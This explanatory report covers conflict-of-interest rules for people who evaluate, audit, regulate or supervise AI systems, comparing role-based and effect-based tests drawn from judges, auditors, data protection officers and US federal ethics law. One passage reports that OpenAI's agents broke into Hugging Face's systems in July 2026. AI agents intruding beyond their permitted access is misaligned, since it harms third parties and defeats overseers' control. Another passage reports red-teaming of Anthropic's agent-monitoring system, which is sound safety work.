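# Conflict-of-interest rules for people who oversee AI systems

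## What a conflict of interest is, and who oversees AI systems

A conflict-of-interest rule limits who may take part in a decision when that person has something at stake besides the purpose of the job. Judges, auditors, doctors and civil servants work under such rules. The same issue now arises for people who judge whether an AI system is safe, approve its release or supervise its use. Demand for them is rising. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document pledging, among other steps, to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators already face an imbalance of power with the companies and potential conflicts of interest.

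In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that many experts on the most advanced AI systems own equity in the companies that make them, and that excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors. A conflict-of-interest rule therefore has to specify who is barred and from what. The rule can be based on a person's position or financial holdings, or on how a particular decision would affect that person's interests.

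### Primary and secondary interests

The usual vocabulary comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Thompson (1993) distinguished the primary interest a professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from secondary interests that could pull against it, such as financial gain. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one. A US Institute of Medicine committee adopted nearly the same definition in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, but referred to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence instead of conditions that tend to produce it.

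The definition applies fairly easily to AI. Here, an overseer is anyone who judges, approves, supervises or can halt an AI system or its developer's conduct. The overseer's primary interest is to judge the system soundly, for the sake of the people it may harm. Money, career, family and loyalty are secondary interests. Most of these are respectable, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in the decision.

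Having a conflict of interest is not misconduct. An auditor who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if the auditor writes a scrupulous and damaging report about it. If the shares did influence the report, the auditor has committed a different and worse offence, such as negligence or bribery, as Thompson (2009) points out in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*. The UK National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) likewise describes conflicts as a normal part of business in any organisation. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2021), written for a board that advised the UK government on data and AI, states that a conflict does not reflect on a member's integrity so long as the member deals with it properly.

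Conflict-of-interest rules do not rely on examining a person's record, although people told they have a conflict often say that money would never sway them and that others should look at theirs. The Institute of Medicine committee gave two reasons. First, outsiders can seldom work out what influenced a decision that rests on many small judgements, and a serious attempt to find out would be slow and would intrude on many people's privacy. Second, most people affected by a decision cannot assess the decision itself, and the experts who can may manage it only after the damage is done. The second reason applies especially to AI, because much of the evidence about an unreleased model is confidential and needs an expert to interpret it.

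A conflict of obligation, in which two duties clash, is different from a conflict of interest. For example, an evaluator might promise a developer confidentiality and then find a flaw that endangers the public. Either the duty to keep the promise or the duty to protect the public could reasonably come first, and barring the evaluator would not resolve the conflict.

Authorities disagree about whether rules should cover apparent conflicts. Thompson and the committee object to rules against "even the appearance" of a conflict. They argue that every conflict is a matter of how things look to people who cannot see motives, and that a loose notion of appearance lets an uninformed or hostile observer cast doubt on proper conduct. The National Audit Office counts perceived conflicts along with actual ones, and sees no need for public bodies to tell them apart, because both call for a declaration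 and some response. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the National Audit Office asks what a reasonable person might believe, and Thompson also wants rules that reasonable people interpret using relevant facts.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long or close, and the person has wide discretion. The harm is greater when more people bear the consequences and when nobody independent reviews the decision. Nearly all of these factors can be present in AI safety evaluation. For example, an evaluator may have wide discretion over which tests to run, and millions of people may use the model afterwards.

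### The ties that create a conflict

Shares are the most obvious financial tie between an overseer and a developer, because the overseer's verdict can change their value. Brundage and colleagues distinguish direct equity in a developer from indirect equity, which a person may hold through an index fund or another company that owns part of the developer. They also note that many leading developers are still private companies, so a former employee may be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

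Some people who oversee AI systems are paid a great deal by the company that develops them, and others almost nothing. In December 2025, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $550,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, whose work feeds into decisions about whether and how to release models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, the researcher behind the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, earned $1 a year for advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, according to Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025). Even an adviser whose pay is too small to sway them can have a conflict of interest, because the post can bring standing and a close working relationship, which are also secondary interests.

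Past and prospective jobs can both create conflicts of interest. A person may still have friends, habits of thought and unsold shares from a past job, or may hope to be hired by a prospective employer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who, in the middle of an evaluation, receives a job offer from the developer at four times his salary. The example is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows a tie that a check on current employment would miss. The prospect of future access can create a similar conflict, because an evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result may still suspect that the next invitation does.

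Family ties have already raised questions about conflicts of interest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators then examined the incident. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The article also mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left to work at METR. According to the article, AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit.

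Self-review occurs when people judge work they did, designed or approved themselves. It creates a conflict of interest even when no money or personal relationship is involved. For example, an engineer who builds a safety filter for a developer and later tests it for an outside evaluator has to be willing to report her own mistakes.

Ideological loyalty is the hardest tie to write rules about. Critics have singled out some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation said that strong views a member had expressed earlier could create a conflict if they kept the member from considering an issue with an open mind. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)* treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure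 and recusal, and political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain. Ideological conflicts are hard to identify partly because a firm opinion about the dangers of AI may be a prejudice or the product of twenty years' work on the subject. Most rules concentrate on money. The Institute of Medicine committee defended this focus because money is easier to measure and compare than other interests, but denied that it is more corrupting.

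### Five kinds of overseer

Staff inside a developer make the earliest of these judgements, which is whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of the company's own leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

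Board members and trustees sit above management. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, that oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) names both as places where serious or unresolved safety concerns should go. Members of such bodies have to decide whether management's answer to a concern is adequate.

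Outside evaluators and auditors test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, and typically decide whether its safeguards work as the company claims. Most have tested models through an external interface, but an embedded evaluator works within the company and has access to its internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois law now requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the state's safety rules.

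Public officials include regulators, inspectors and government advisers. A regulator may have to decide whether to act against a developer that has failed to fix a danger. Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious concerns to reach a government body when other mechanisms have failed.

Workers who supervise a deployed system are probably the largest group of overseers, and the least like auditors. A loan officer who reviews an AI system's loan refusals decides whether each one should stand. She is unlikely to own shares in the developer, but her bonus may depend on how many cases she clears in a day, and her manager may have chosen the system.

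### The role test and the effect test

A role test bars a person because of a position, relationship or holding, regardless of how the decision would affect it. The drafter must specify which ties count, how recent or close they must be, and which posts or decisions they rule out. In Thompson's medical example, no employee of a company that makes a drug may sit on the committee writing treatment guidelines that cover it. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Applying either rule requires knowing only whether the tie exists. A rule that bans only holdings above a certain sum is still a role test, because the threshold depends on the size of the holding and not on how the decision would affect it.

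An effect test bars a person from a decision that would foreseeably affect their interests enough to matter. It compares how the person would fare under each possible outcome. A purely financial version would bar an overseer if the foreseeable difference between her net worth after a finding of "safe" and after a finding of "unsafe" exceeded a set amount. The drafter must set that amount, say how probable an effect must be to count as foreseeable, and decide whether a spouse's interests count as the overseer's own. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's policy comes close to this approach in places. It required the Centre's chair and executive director to consider how seriously a member's interest bore on the matter under discussion, and whether the member might gain an unfair advantage by influencing it.

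Both tests apply before the decision, and neither looks into motives. An honest overseer can fail either one.

### What happens to a person with a conflict

The lightest remedy is to disclose the interest. Thompson regards disclosure as usually insufficient alone but necessary for the other remedies, since nobody can manage or prohibit an interest they do not know about.

Recusal means standing aside from one decision while keeping the post. Board members of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation who had a conflict of interest in a matter had to leave the meeting while colleagues discussed it, unless the board expressly invited them to stay only to provide information.

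Divestment removes the interest, for example by selling the shares. A blind trust is a weaker measure, in which the owner keeps the wealth but hands control of the investments to a trustee who does not tell the owner what they are.

A waiver is formal permission to take part despite the conflict. The Institute of Medicine committee thought one might be justified when, for example, a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery is the only person who can make sure that doctors administer it safely in an early trial. The committee thought such cases should be exceptional. A waiver can come with limits on what the person does. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar limits for recent employees of AI companies, who could work on a narrow technical part of an audit led by someone else.

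Disqualification bars a person from the post altogether. Officials could advise ministers that a candidate's conflict was too great for them to join the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, or that the candidate should join only after resigning from a conflicting position.

### An invented case

A former employee of company A, an AI developer, still owns $400,000 of its shares. That is a little under nine months of the base salary OpenAI was offering its head of preparedness, so the sum is substantial even by the standards of a well-paid field. Three requests reach her:

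- (i) to judge whether A's new model is safe to release;
- (ii) to judge whether a new model from B, a rival of A, is safe to release;
- (iii) to help write a testing standard that will apply to all developers, A and B included.

Her past job and shares are the same each time, but she faces a different decision, and the role test and the effect test can give different results.

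## The case for barring people by role or holding

A simple rule would bar anyone who owns shares in a developer from judging that developer's models. A brokerage statement or the company's share register would be enough to apply it to the former employee of company A. Nobody would have to predict how investors would react to a finding of "unsafe", or how much of her $400,000 she would lose. Such predictions are difficult and open to dispute, and the person who knows enough to make one is often the person with the conflict.

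A role test is also easier to apply without seeming to accuse anyone of a bad motive. A chair can tell a colleague that all shareholders must leave the room without judging her personally. If he had to tell her that her stake looks big enough to sway her, he might prefer to say nothing.

An organisation can also apply a role test before any decision comes up. It can publish a list of forbidden ties, screen people when it hires them and give candidates time to sell their shares. Outsiders can check afterwards whether the test was followed. A journalist may be able to find out whether an evaluator owned shares, but is unlikely to learn what the evaluator expected to gain.

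Another reason to bar people by role or holding is that they may not notice their own bias. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that bias is easy to attribute to others and hard to discern in oneself. If that is right (and experiments can test it), it does little good to ask an overseer whether her shares will affect her judgment, or to rely on her to step aside when she feels that they do. The same bias could distort an effect test, which in practice may start from her own estimate of what she stands to gain.

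The last argument, and the hardest to verify, is that these bars support public trust. The court in *Williams* held that people will accept what judges decide only if justice both is impartial and appears so. It argued this from principle and cited no measurements of trust. Still, members of the public can apply a role test themselves. They can understand a statement that no evaluator held shares in the developer without having to trust someone's calculation that an evaluator's shares were too few to matter.

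How far a rule delivers these advantages depends on its drafting, and the older professions have drafted role tests in quite different ways.

### Judges

Federal judges in the United States are subject to one of the strictest rules of this kind. Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code requires a judge to withdraw from a case if the judge, the judge's spouse or a minor child in the household has a financial interest in one of the parties. The statute defines a financial interest as ownership "however small", or a position as director, adviser or other active participant in the party's affairs. A judge who knows that she owns one share in a company may not hear a case against it, even if the verdict could not affect the share price.

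The same clause also contains an effect test, which disqualifies a judge who has "any other interest that could be substantially affected by the outcome". Suppose a judge owns land next to a factory, and other neighbours sue the factory's owner. She has no stake in the owner, so the ban on financial interests in a party does not apply to her. But the effect test disqualifies her if a ruling could close the factory and substantially raise the value of her land. Congress thus used a role test for ownership in a party, which it could define precisely, and an effect test for all the ties it could not list.

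The rule has exceptions for some kinds of ownership. Shares in a mutual fund do not count as an interest in the companies the fund holds, unless the judge helps manage the fund. A deposit in a mutual savings association, a policy with a mutual insurer or a government bond counts only if the case's outcome could substantially affect its value.

Other grounds in section 455 concern jobs and relatives. A judge may not sit in a matter in which she served as a lawyer or on which she advised while working for the government. She must also withdraw if a relative as close as an uncle or niece is a party, a party's director or a lawyer in the case. Under the statute, judges should keep themselves informed about their own finances and make a reasonable effort to learn about those of their spouse and minor children.

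The parties cannot waive any of these specific grounds. They can waive only the general ground, that the judge's impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", and only after the judge has disclosed the reason on the record. When Congress rewrote the section in 1974, a White House memorandum noted that the bill was stricter on waivers than the Canon of Judicial Ethics, the profession's own code. The stricter rule makes sense because a litigant is in a poor position to refuse a favour to the judge who will decide the case.

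If a judge has already spent substantial time on a case when the shareholding comes to light, she may sell the shares and stay on the case, unless the outcome could have substantially affected the holding. The statute therefore makes this exception only for small holdings, where the ban is a precaution.

Constitutional law sets a minimum standard beneath the statute. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a man's conviction for possessing alcohol during Prohibition. The mayor of North College Hill, a small Ohio village, had tried him without a jury and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Such costs added about $100 a month to his salary. Ohio's lawyers argued that these sums were too small to influence a judge and that the evidence of guilt was clear in any case. The court held that a procedure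 denies due process if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour one side, even if some mayors would be honourable enough to resist.

The $12 depended on the verdict, so this part of the reasoning resembles an effect test. But the Supreme Court had a second ground, the mayor's position. Between May and December 1923, the village court had collected more than $20,000 in fines, of which $4,471.25 went to the village's general funds. Pugh, who was responsible for the village's finances as mayor, also judged the cases that produced the fines. He had said that he would keep the "liquor court" going if the village needed the money. The Supreme Court held that a person who has to occupy "two practically and seriously inconsistent positions, one partisan and the other judicial" cannot give a defendant due process. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), it confirmed that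 this principle applied even if a mayor received no share of the fees, because responsibility for a budget that relied on the fines could be enough to tempt him.

*Tumey* also describes a purer role test. English common law disqualified a justice of the peace for the slightest financial interest, and some American courts held that citizens and taxpayers could not sit in suits against their own town. Other courts and legislatures came to regard such strictness as "inconvenient, impracticable, and unnecessary", and allowed very remote interests. The Supreme Court itself did not bar all mayors from acting as judges, because the fines for most village offences are too small to matter to a village's budget.

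*Williams* concerned self-review, and the judge had no money at stake. As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille approved a subordinate's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, a lower court ordered a new sentencing hearing because it found that the prosecution had suppressed evidence. Castille, by then chief justice of Pennsylvania, refused to recuse himself and joined the decision that reinstated the death sentence.

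The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a judge may not sit in a case after "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" about the defendant. The court reasoned that such a judge might be so attached to his earlier position that he would, even unconsciously, avoid appearing to have been wrong. It built on *In re Murchison* (1955), in which a judge had charged two witnesses with offences and then tried them himself. Pennsylvania argued that Castille, the judge in question, had merely read a memo of a page and a half. The majority noted that his prosecutor's office could not have sought a death sentence without his approval, and that he had told voters he "sent 45 people to death rows". The court also held that it did not matter that his vote had not decided the outcome, because nobody can find out how far he influenced his colleagues in confidential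 discussions.

Chief Justice Roberts dissented. He wrote that Castille, as a judge, had to consider whether Williams had filed his fifth petition too late, an issue Castille had never considered as a prosecutor. Roberts wanted to focus on the particular question a judge was deciding, much as an effect test does. The majority thought that a former prosecutor could want to preserve the original result whatever legal question the appeal raised. An engineer who tests her own safety filter for an outside evaluator could similarly want it to pass, and selling all her shares would not remove that motive.

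### Company auditors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the independence rules for accountants who audit companies on US markets. Under Rule 2-01, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accountant is not independent if the accounting firm, any "covered person" in the firm, or a member of that person's immediate family has any direct investment in the client, such as stocks, bonds, notes or options. An SEC release explains that covered persons include the audit team and the people above them in the chain of command.

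Limiting the ban to "covered persons" keeps it from applying to everyone a large firm employs. The same limit would be useful to an organisation that evaluates AI models, but someone would have to decide how far up the management chain the ban should apply. A manager who assigns staff to an evaluation might never see a test result but could still bias the evaluation by choosing a lenient team.

An auditor's indirect interest counts only if it is material, so someone must judge its size when the auditor invests through an intermediary. However, the investment counts as direct if the auditor takes part in the intermediary's investment decisions. The judges' exception for mutual funds similarly depends on whether the judge has any say in what the fund buys.

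A general standard lies behind the specific bans. An accountant fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant could not be objective and impartial. The official text describes its list of forbidden ties as "non-exclusive" (SEC, 2021), so an accountant with none of the listed ties may still lack independence. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) lists four warning signs:

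- the auditor and the client have a mutual or conflicting interest;
- the auditor ends up auditing the auditor's own work;
- the auditor acts as the client's manager or employee;
- the auditor acts as the client's advocate.

Three of the four concern what the auditor does for the client, and would apply to an accountant who had never owned a share. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2021) states in an alert that any conclusion about independence depends on facts and circumstances. Auditing has perhaps the most detailed list of forbidden ties of any field, and even that list does not settle every case.

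### Data protection officers

A data protection officer is probably the closest of these figures to a safety reviewer inside an AI company. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the officer monitors whether an organisation handles personal data lawfully. The officer may be an employee of the organisation, but takes no instructions about this work and reports to the highest level of management. Article 38(6) allows the officer to have other duties, provided that they "do not result in a conflict of interests", but it does not name any forbidden job.

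The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a conflict of interests for a data protection officer in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC, an employee, chaired the company's works council, which represents staff, and also became its data protection officer in 2015. X-FAB regarded the two posts as incompatible and removed him as officer in December 2017, at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. The court held that an officer may in principle do other work, but may not have duties that involve determining "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer has to review those independently. National courts must decide case by case whether someone's duties go that far, taking into account how the organisation is structured.

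This is still a role test, because it depends on the officer's powers and not on what he would gain or lose from a particular review. But somebody has to find out what work he does, since his job title is not enough to apply the test.

Germany's Federal Labour Court then assessed FC's case and upheld his removal as data protection officer. Its press release, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023), explains that a works council decides, within the law, which personal data to request from the employer and how to process them. To that extent, the council determines the purposes and means of processing. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could serve as data protection officer, but it ruled out the chair, who represents the council in acting on its resolutions. Its case-by-case inquiry thus ended in something close to a ban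 on works council chairs holding the role. The press release calls the two jobs "typically" incompatible, while the headnote to the judgment, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), states without qualification that their duties cannot be reconciled.

EU guidelines bar people from serving as data protection officers based on both title and function. According to Bird & Bird's *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines on Data Protection Officers*, they rule out senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of marketing, human resources and IT, as well as people in lower posts whose work leads them to determine the purposes and means of processing. In an AI company, the same approach would exclude the chief executive from a safety review panel by title, but a product manager only if she had chosen the safeguards under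 review.

### Research ethics boards and regulators' staff

Research ethics boards decide whether studies on human participants may go ahead, and universities often earn money from the studies that their own boards review. AAHRPP, a US body that accredits programmes for protecting research participants, therefore requires universities to keep reviewing studies separate from earning money from them. Under AAHRPP's *Element II.1.C*, the director of grants, the vice president for research and any dean responsible for raising research funds should not serve on the board or help to run its daily work. The restriction on daily work matters because someone who sorts incoming proposals can speed up a lucrative one without voting on it.

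Some ethics boards are themselves businesses, and AAHRPP says their members should not own equity in the company that runs the board, because that company profits when satisfied clients return. An AI evaluator who owns part of the evaluation company has the same conflict, which a rule covering only shares in AI developers would miss.

Regulators often go further and forbid their staff to hold shares across a whole industry, whichever companies they work on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, applies such a rule to employees who must file financial disclosure reports, and to their spouses and minor children. With some exceptions, they may not hold a financial interest in any "significantly regulated organization". A company qualifies if FDA-regulated products made up at least ten per cent of its gross sales in the previous financial year.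 A company with no such sales can also qualify if its research is likely to lead to regulated products. An official who reviews heart valves therefore may not own shares in a vaccine maker, or in a biotechnology start-up that has yet to sell anything.

Because the ban is broad, the FDA can move staff between files without checking their investments each time. Its ten per cent threshold would work badly for AI, however. A large technology group might earn less than ten per cent of its revenue from AI models and still be one of the most important developers, so an AI regulator that copied the threshold could leave its staff free to own the group's shares.

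### The three requests again

The former employee of company A is asked to judge A's new model, to judge a model from its rival B, and to help write a testing standard for all developers. Three simplified role tests, each modelled on rules from the older fields, give these answers on whether she may take part.

| Rule | (i) A's model | (ii) B's model | (iii) Testing standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares in the developer under review | No | Yes | Yes |
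| No shares in any AI developer | No | No | No |
| No review of a system one designed or approved | Only if she did not work on it | Yes | Yes |

The first rule is close to the one for judges and auditors. It clearly bars her from judging A's model. It lets her judge B's, although a damaging verdict on a rival could raise the value of her own shares. Section 455 could bar her from judging B's model only under its effect test. The first rule also does not cover the testing standard, because a standard has no single developer under review.

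The second rule follows the FDA's approach and keeps her out of all three decisions, whether or not the standard would change the value of her shares. If she sold them, the first two rules would no longer restrict her. But A may be a private company whose shares she cannot sell at short notice, in which case the industry-wide ban would exclude her from the work until she could. A sale would make no difference under the third rule, which depends on her past work.

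Each rule gives a quick answer, but the answers conflict, and the idea of a role test doesn't determine which rule to choose. The drafter has to consider in advance which ties tend to distort which decisions. This is also a forecast, but the drafter makes it once for a whole class of people, without a particular verdict in mind or a shareholder arguing her own case.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about role tests is that they exclude people whose ties are harmless. One share in a very large company will not tempt a judge, but the "however small" rule still disqualifies her. Auditors had a similar complaint about loans. The SEC's rules treated auditors as not independent if they had borrowed from an audit client, with exceptions for a few kinds of loan, such as those on cars and primary residences. Student loans were not among the original exceptions, according to Cohen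 & Co's *SEC modernizes auditor independence rules*. An accountant who owed a student loan to an audit client could therefore fail the independence test.

Defenders can reply that the SEC later fixed this by adding an exception for student loans that an accountant took out on normal terms before becoming a covered person. The exception was itself a general rule, so nobody had to weigh each accountant's debts. Defenders can also argue that excluding someone needlessly often does little harm. For example, a court can usually give the case to another judge.

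This second reply depends on how much harm a biased verdict does compared with replacing an evaluator needlessly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 would-be evaluators own shares in the developers they would judge, and that the shares would bias ten of them. A role test excludes all 100, including 90 who would have been fine. Suppose also that an effect test would catch six of the ten and exclude nobody needlessly, so that four biased evaluators get through. The role test is then better only if four biased verdicts do more harm than 90 needless replacements, so each biased verdict must do more than 22.5 times as much harm as each replacement. That may well be true in a large court system. It is less obvious in AI safety, where experts without shares are scarce and evaluators are harder to replace, although a biased verdict on a dangerous model could also do great harm.

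Role tests also miss harmful ties outside the listed categories. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes how Judge Barbier had lent money to companies in a case before him by buying their debentures, a kind of bond. An appeals court ruled that the debentures did not give him a "financial interest" in a party, although a single share of Halliburton or Transocean stock would have disqualified him. The law treats a large loan more leniently than a trivial shareholding, unless the outcome of the case could substantially affect the loan. Friendship with a developer's founder, or the hope of a job at the company, may be even harder to list.

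A drafter can respond by lengthening the list, and the SEC's rule for auditors, Rule 2-01, covers bonds and notes. A general standard usually covers ties that nobody thought to list, such as Rule 2-01's reasonable-investor test or section 455's test of reasonable doubts about impartiality. These standards work, but they bring back the case-by-case judgement role tests were meant to avoid. Role tests therefore seem insufficient on their own, and both section 455 and Rule 2-01 are built on that assumption.

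Rules that bar people by role or holding can also be evaded. A company that may not appoint its head of IT as data protection officer could give him a lower title and leave his duties unchanged. The EU guidelines address this by including lower posts that carry the same powers. An investor could also move shares into a spouse's name, which clauses covering family members' holdings address.

A rule based on a person's actual powers is harder to evade, but it is also slower to apply and less predictable. X-FAB removed FC as data protection officer in December 2017. Two German courts ruled for him before the case went to the EU Court of Justice and back to Germany, where the final judgment came in June 2023, five and a half years after his removal. If the rule had been a list of forbidden titles that included chair of the works council, X-FAB would have known before appointing him that he could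 not hold the post.

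## The case for judging each decision by its effect

Role tests are quick to apply because they ignore the decision being made. The best argument for an effect test, which looks at the decision, is that it checks whether the decision gives someone a reason to cheat. The former employee of company A has a financial reason to cheat only if one verdict would make her $400,000 of shares worth more than another would. If a decision cannot affect the value of her shares, they are no reason to exclude her from it.

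Judging each decision by its effect also keeps experts available. *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives an invented example. A university researcher joins a committee that advises the government on medical devices. Alpha Medical, a manufacturer, has hired his university to help develop a kidney dialysis device. He may judge Alpha's new heart device, because nothing suggests that the committee's view of it would affect the dialysis contract, but he may not judge the dialysis device, because the contract obliges the university to do more testing if the committee raises problems. A ban on everyone with a tie to Alpha would have kept him from judging the heart device too.

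Effect tests also catch people whose position looks harmless. In another of the regulations' examples, an employee of the Bureau of Land Management owns undeveloped land in New Mexico, next to federal land that the Bureau plans to lease to a mining company. He has no tie to the company, so a list of forbidden shareholdings would not cover him. But the lease would raise the value of his land, so he may not work on the lease without a waiver. Similarly, an AI evaluator might own no shares in any developer but own part of a firm that sells safety software, which developers would have to buy if she failed their models.

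### US federal law, step by step

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in certain decisions that affect their own finances. The ban also covers temporary advisers and the staff and directors of Federal Reserve banks. *Disqualifying financial interests*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the main terms. The ban applies only if the official's role, the kind of decision and its effect all meet these definitions.

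The rule applies only if the official participates "personally and substantially". Personal participation is direct, and includes actively supervising a subordinate who does the work. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not determine the outcome. Approving one critical step can be enough, while many minor tasks may not be. For example, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a corporation that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire, because that is a peripheral issue. Similarly, signing off the results of an AI evaluation would be substantial participation, but booking the computers for it would not.

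The decision must also be a "particular matter", meaning it focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants and safety standards for trucks on interstate highways both qualify, but a change to health and safety rules for every employer in the country does not. A broad health care reform bill is not a particular matter, but a section of it that limits drug prices is, because that section focuses on pharmaceutical companies.

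Besides the official's own finances, Section 208 covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, and any organisation that the official serves as a director, trustee or employee. An official who is an unpaid director of a charity therefore may not help to review the charity's grant application, although she would gain nothing herself. Section 208 also covers the interests of a company with which the official is negotiating a job, and *§ 2635.601 Overview*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies a recusal requirement to officials who are seeking outside work. Under such a rule, an evaluator who received a job offer from the developer halfway through an evaluation would have to stand aside, whatever her current employment.

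Finally, the decision must have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of these interests. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the decision and the gain or loss, even if the gain or loss comes much later. An effect does not qualify if it depends on a long chain of speculative events or comes only through the general economy. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility it will happen. Nobody has to know how large it would be, and "the dollar amount of the gain or loss is immaterial".

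That last clause makes the federal test much stricter than its other terms suggest. An official who could foreseeably gain $50 from a decision faces the same ban as one who could gain $50,000. Either official must stand aside or sell the asset unless an exemption or waiver applies.

### Exemptions for small holdings

The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets section 208, exempts some interests that it considers too remote or too small to affect an official's work. Before it issued general exemptions in 1996, agencies had been "routinely issuing waivers" for individual officials, according to the Federal Register (1996). The 2009 edition of the regulations sets these limits on what an official, a spouse and minor children may own between them:

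| Holding | Limit |
|---|---|
| Listed shares in companies that are parties to the matter, such as bidders | $15,000 in total |
| Listed shares in other companies that the matter affects, such as a bidder's rivals | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties |
| Listed shares in companies that a general rule affects | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them |
| Mutual funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 in total |
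| Diversified mutual funds | None |

The regulations that contain these exemptions were still in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *§ 2640.101 Purpose*). The dollar limits can change, so an organisation that wants to copy them should check the latest text. For example, the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised one limit from $5,000 to $15,000.

The limits apply to the size of the holding, not the gain or loss, so this part of the law works like a role test. That can produce odd results. An official with $14,000 of listed shares may rule on a company even if an adverse ruling would bankrupt it and cost her all $14,000. A colleague with $16,000 of shares in a much larger company is barred from making a ruling that would move its share price by 0.1 per cent and change his wealth by $16. The Office presumably accepted such results because the value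 of listed shares is easy to check. Section 455, the statute on judges, combines the two tests the other way round by banning ownership, with a few exceptions that depend on the effect.

Whether an official may work on a matter can also change with the stock market. In one example, an employee monitors a company's contract while owning less than $15,000 of its stock. When his stock rises to $17,500, he has to stop monitoring the contract, sell the excess or seek a waiver. The regulations suggest leaving a standing order with a broker to sell whenever the value passes the $15,000 limit.

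None of the share exemptions would apply to the former employee of company A. Her holding is far above every limit, and if A is a private company, its shares would not qualify at any value.

### Two kinds of waiver

An agency can issue an ordinary waiver if the official's interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of their work. The official must first disclose the interest in full. The person responsible for appointing them, or a delegate, must then decide in writing before the official does any work on the matter.

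The regulations list what the appointing official may consider, including the likely gain or loss, the value of the holding compared with the person's total assets, how much discretion the person has, and the need for the person's services. Because the holding is compared with total assets, $400,000 of shares would matter less for someone worth $10 million (4 per cent) than for someone worth $500,000 (80 per cent). Statements about the person's good character are not a basis for a waiver.

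The second kind of waiver is for temporary officials on advisory committees, who are often outside experts. The appointing official must certify that the need for the person's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest", so this waiver can permit a large conflict if the person is valuable enough. The regulations allow the official to consider how unusual the expert's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find a similar expert without the conflict. AI agencies could easily make this argument, because so many experts on advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. But being hard to replace doesn't make an expert less biased, so a committee that relies on this waiver needs some other protection, such as limits on what she may decide.

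The public can request copies of both kinds of waiver, although an agency may withhold some of the information in them.

### California's test

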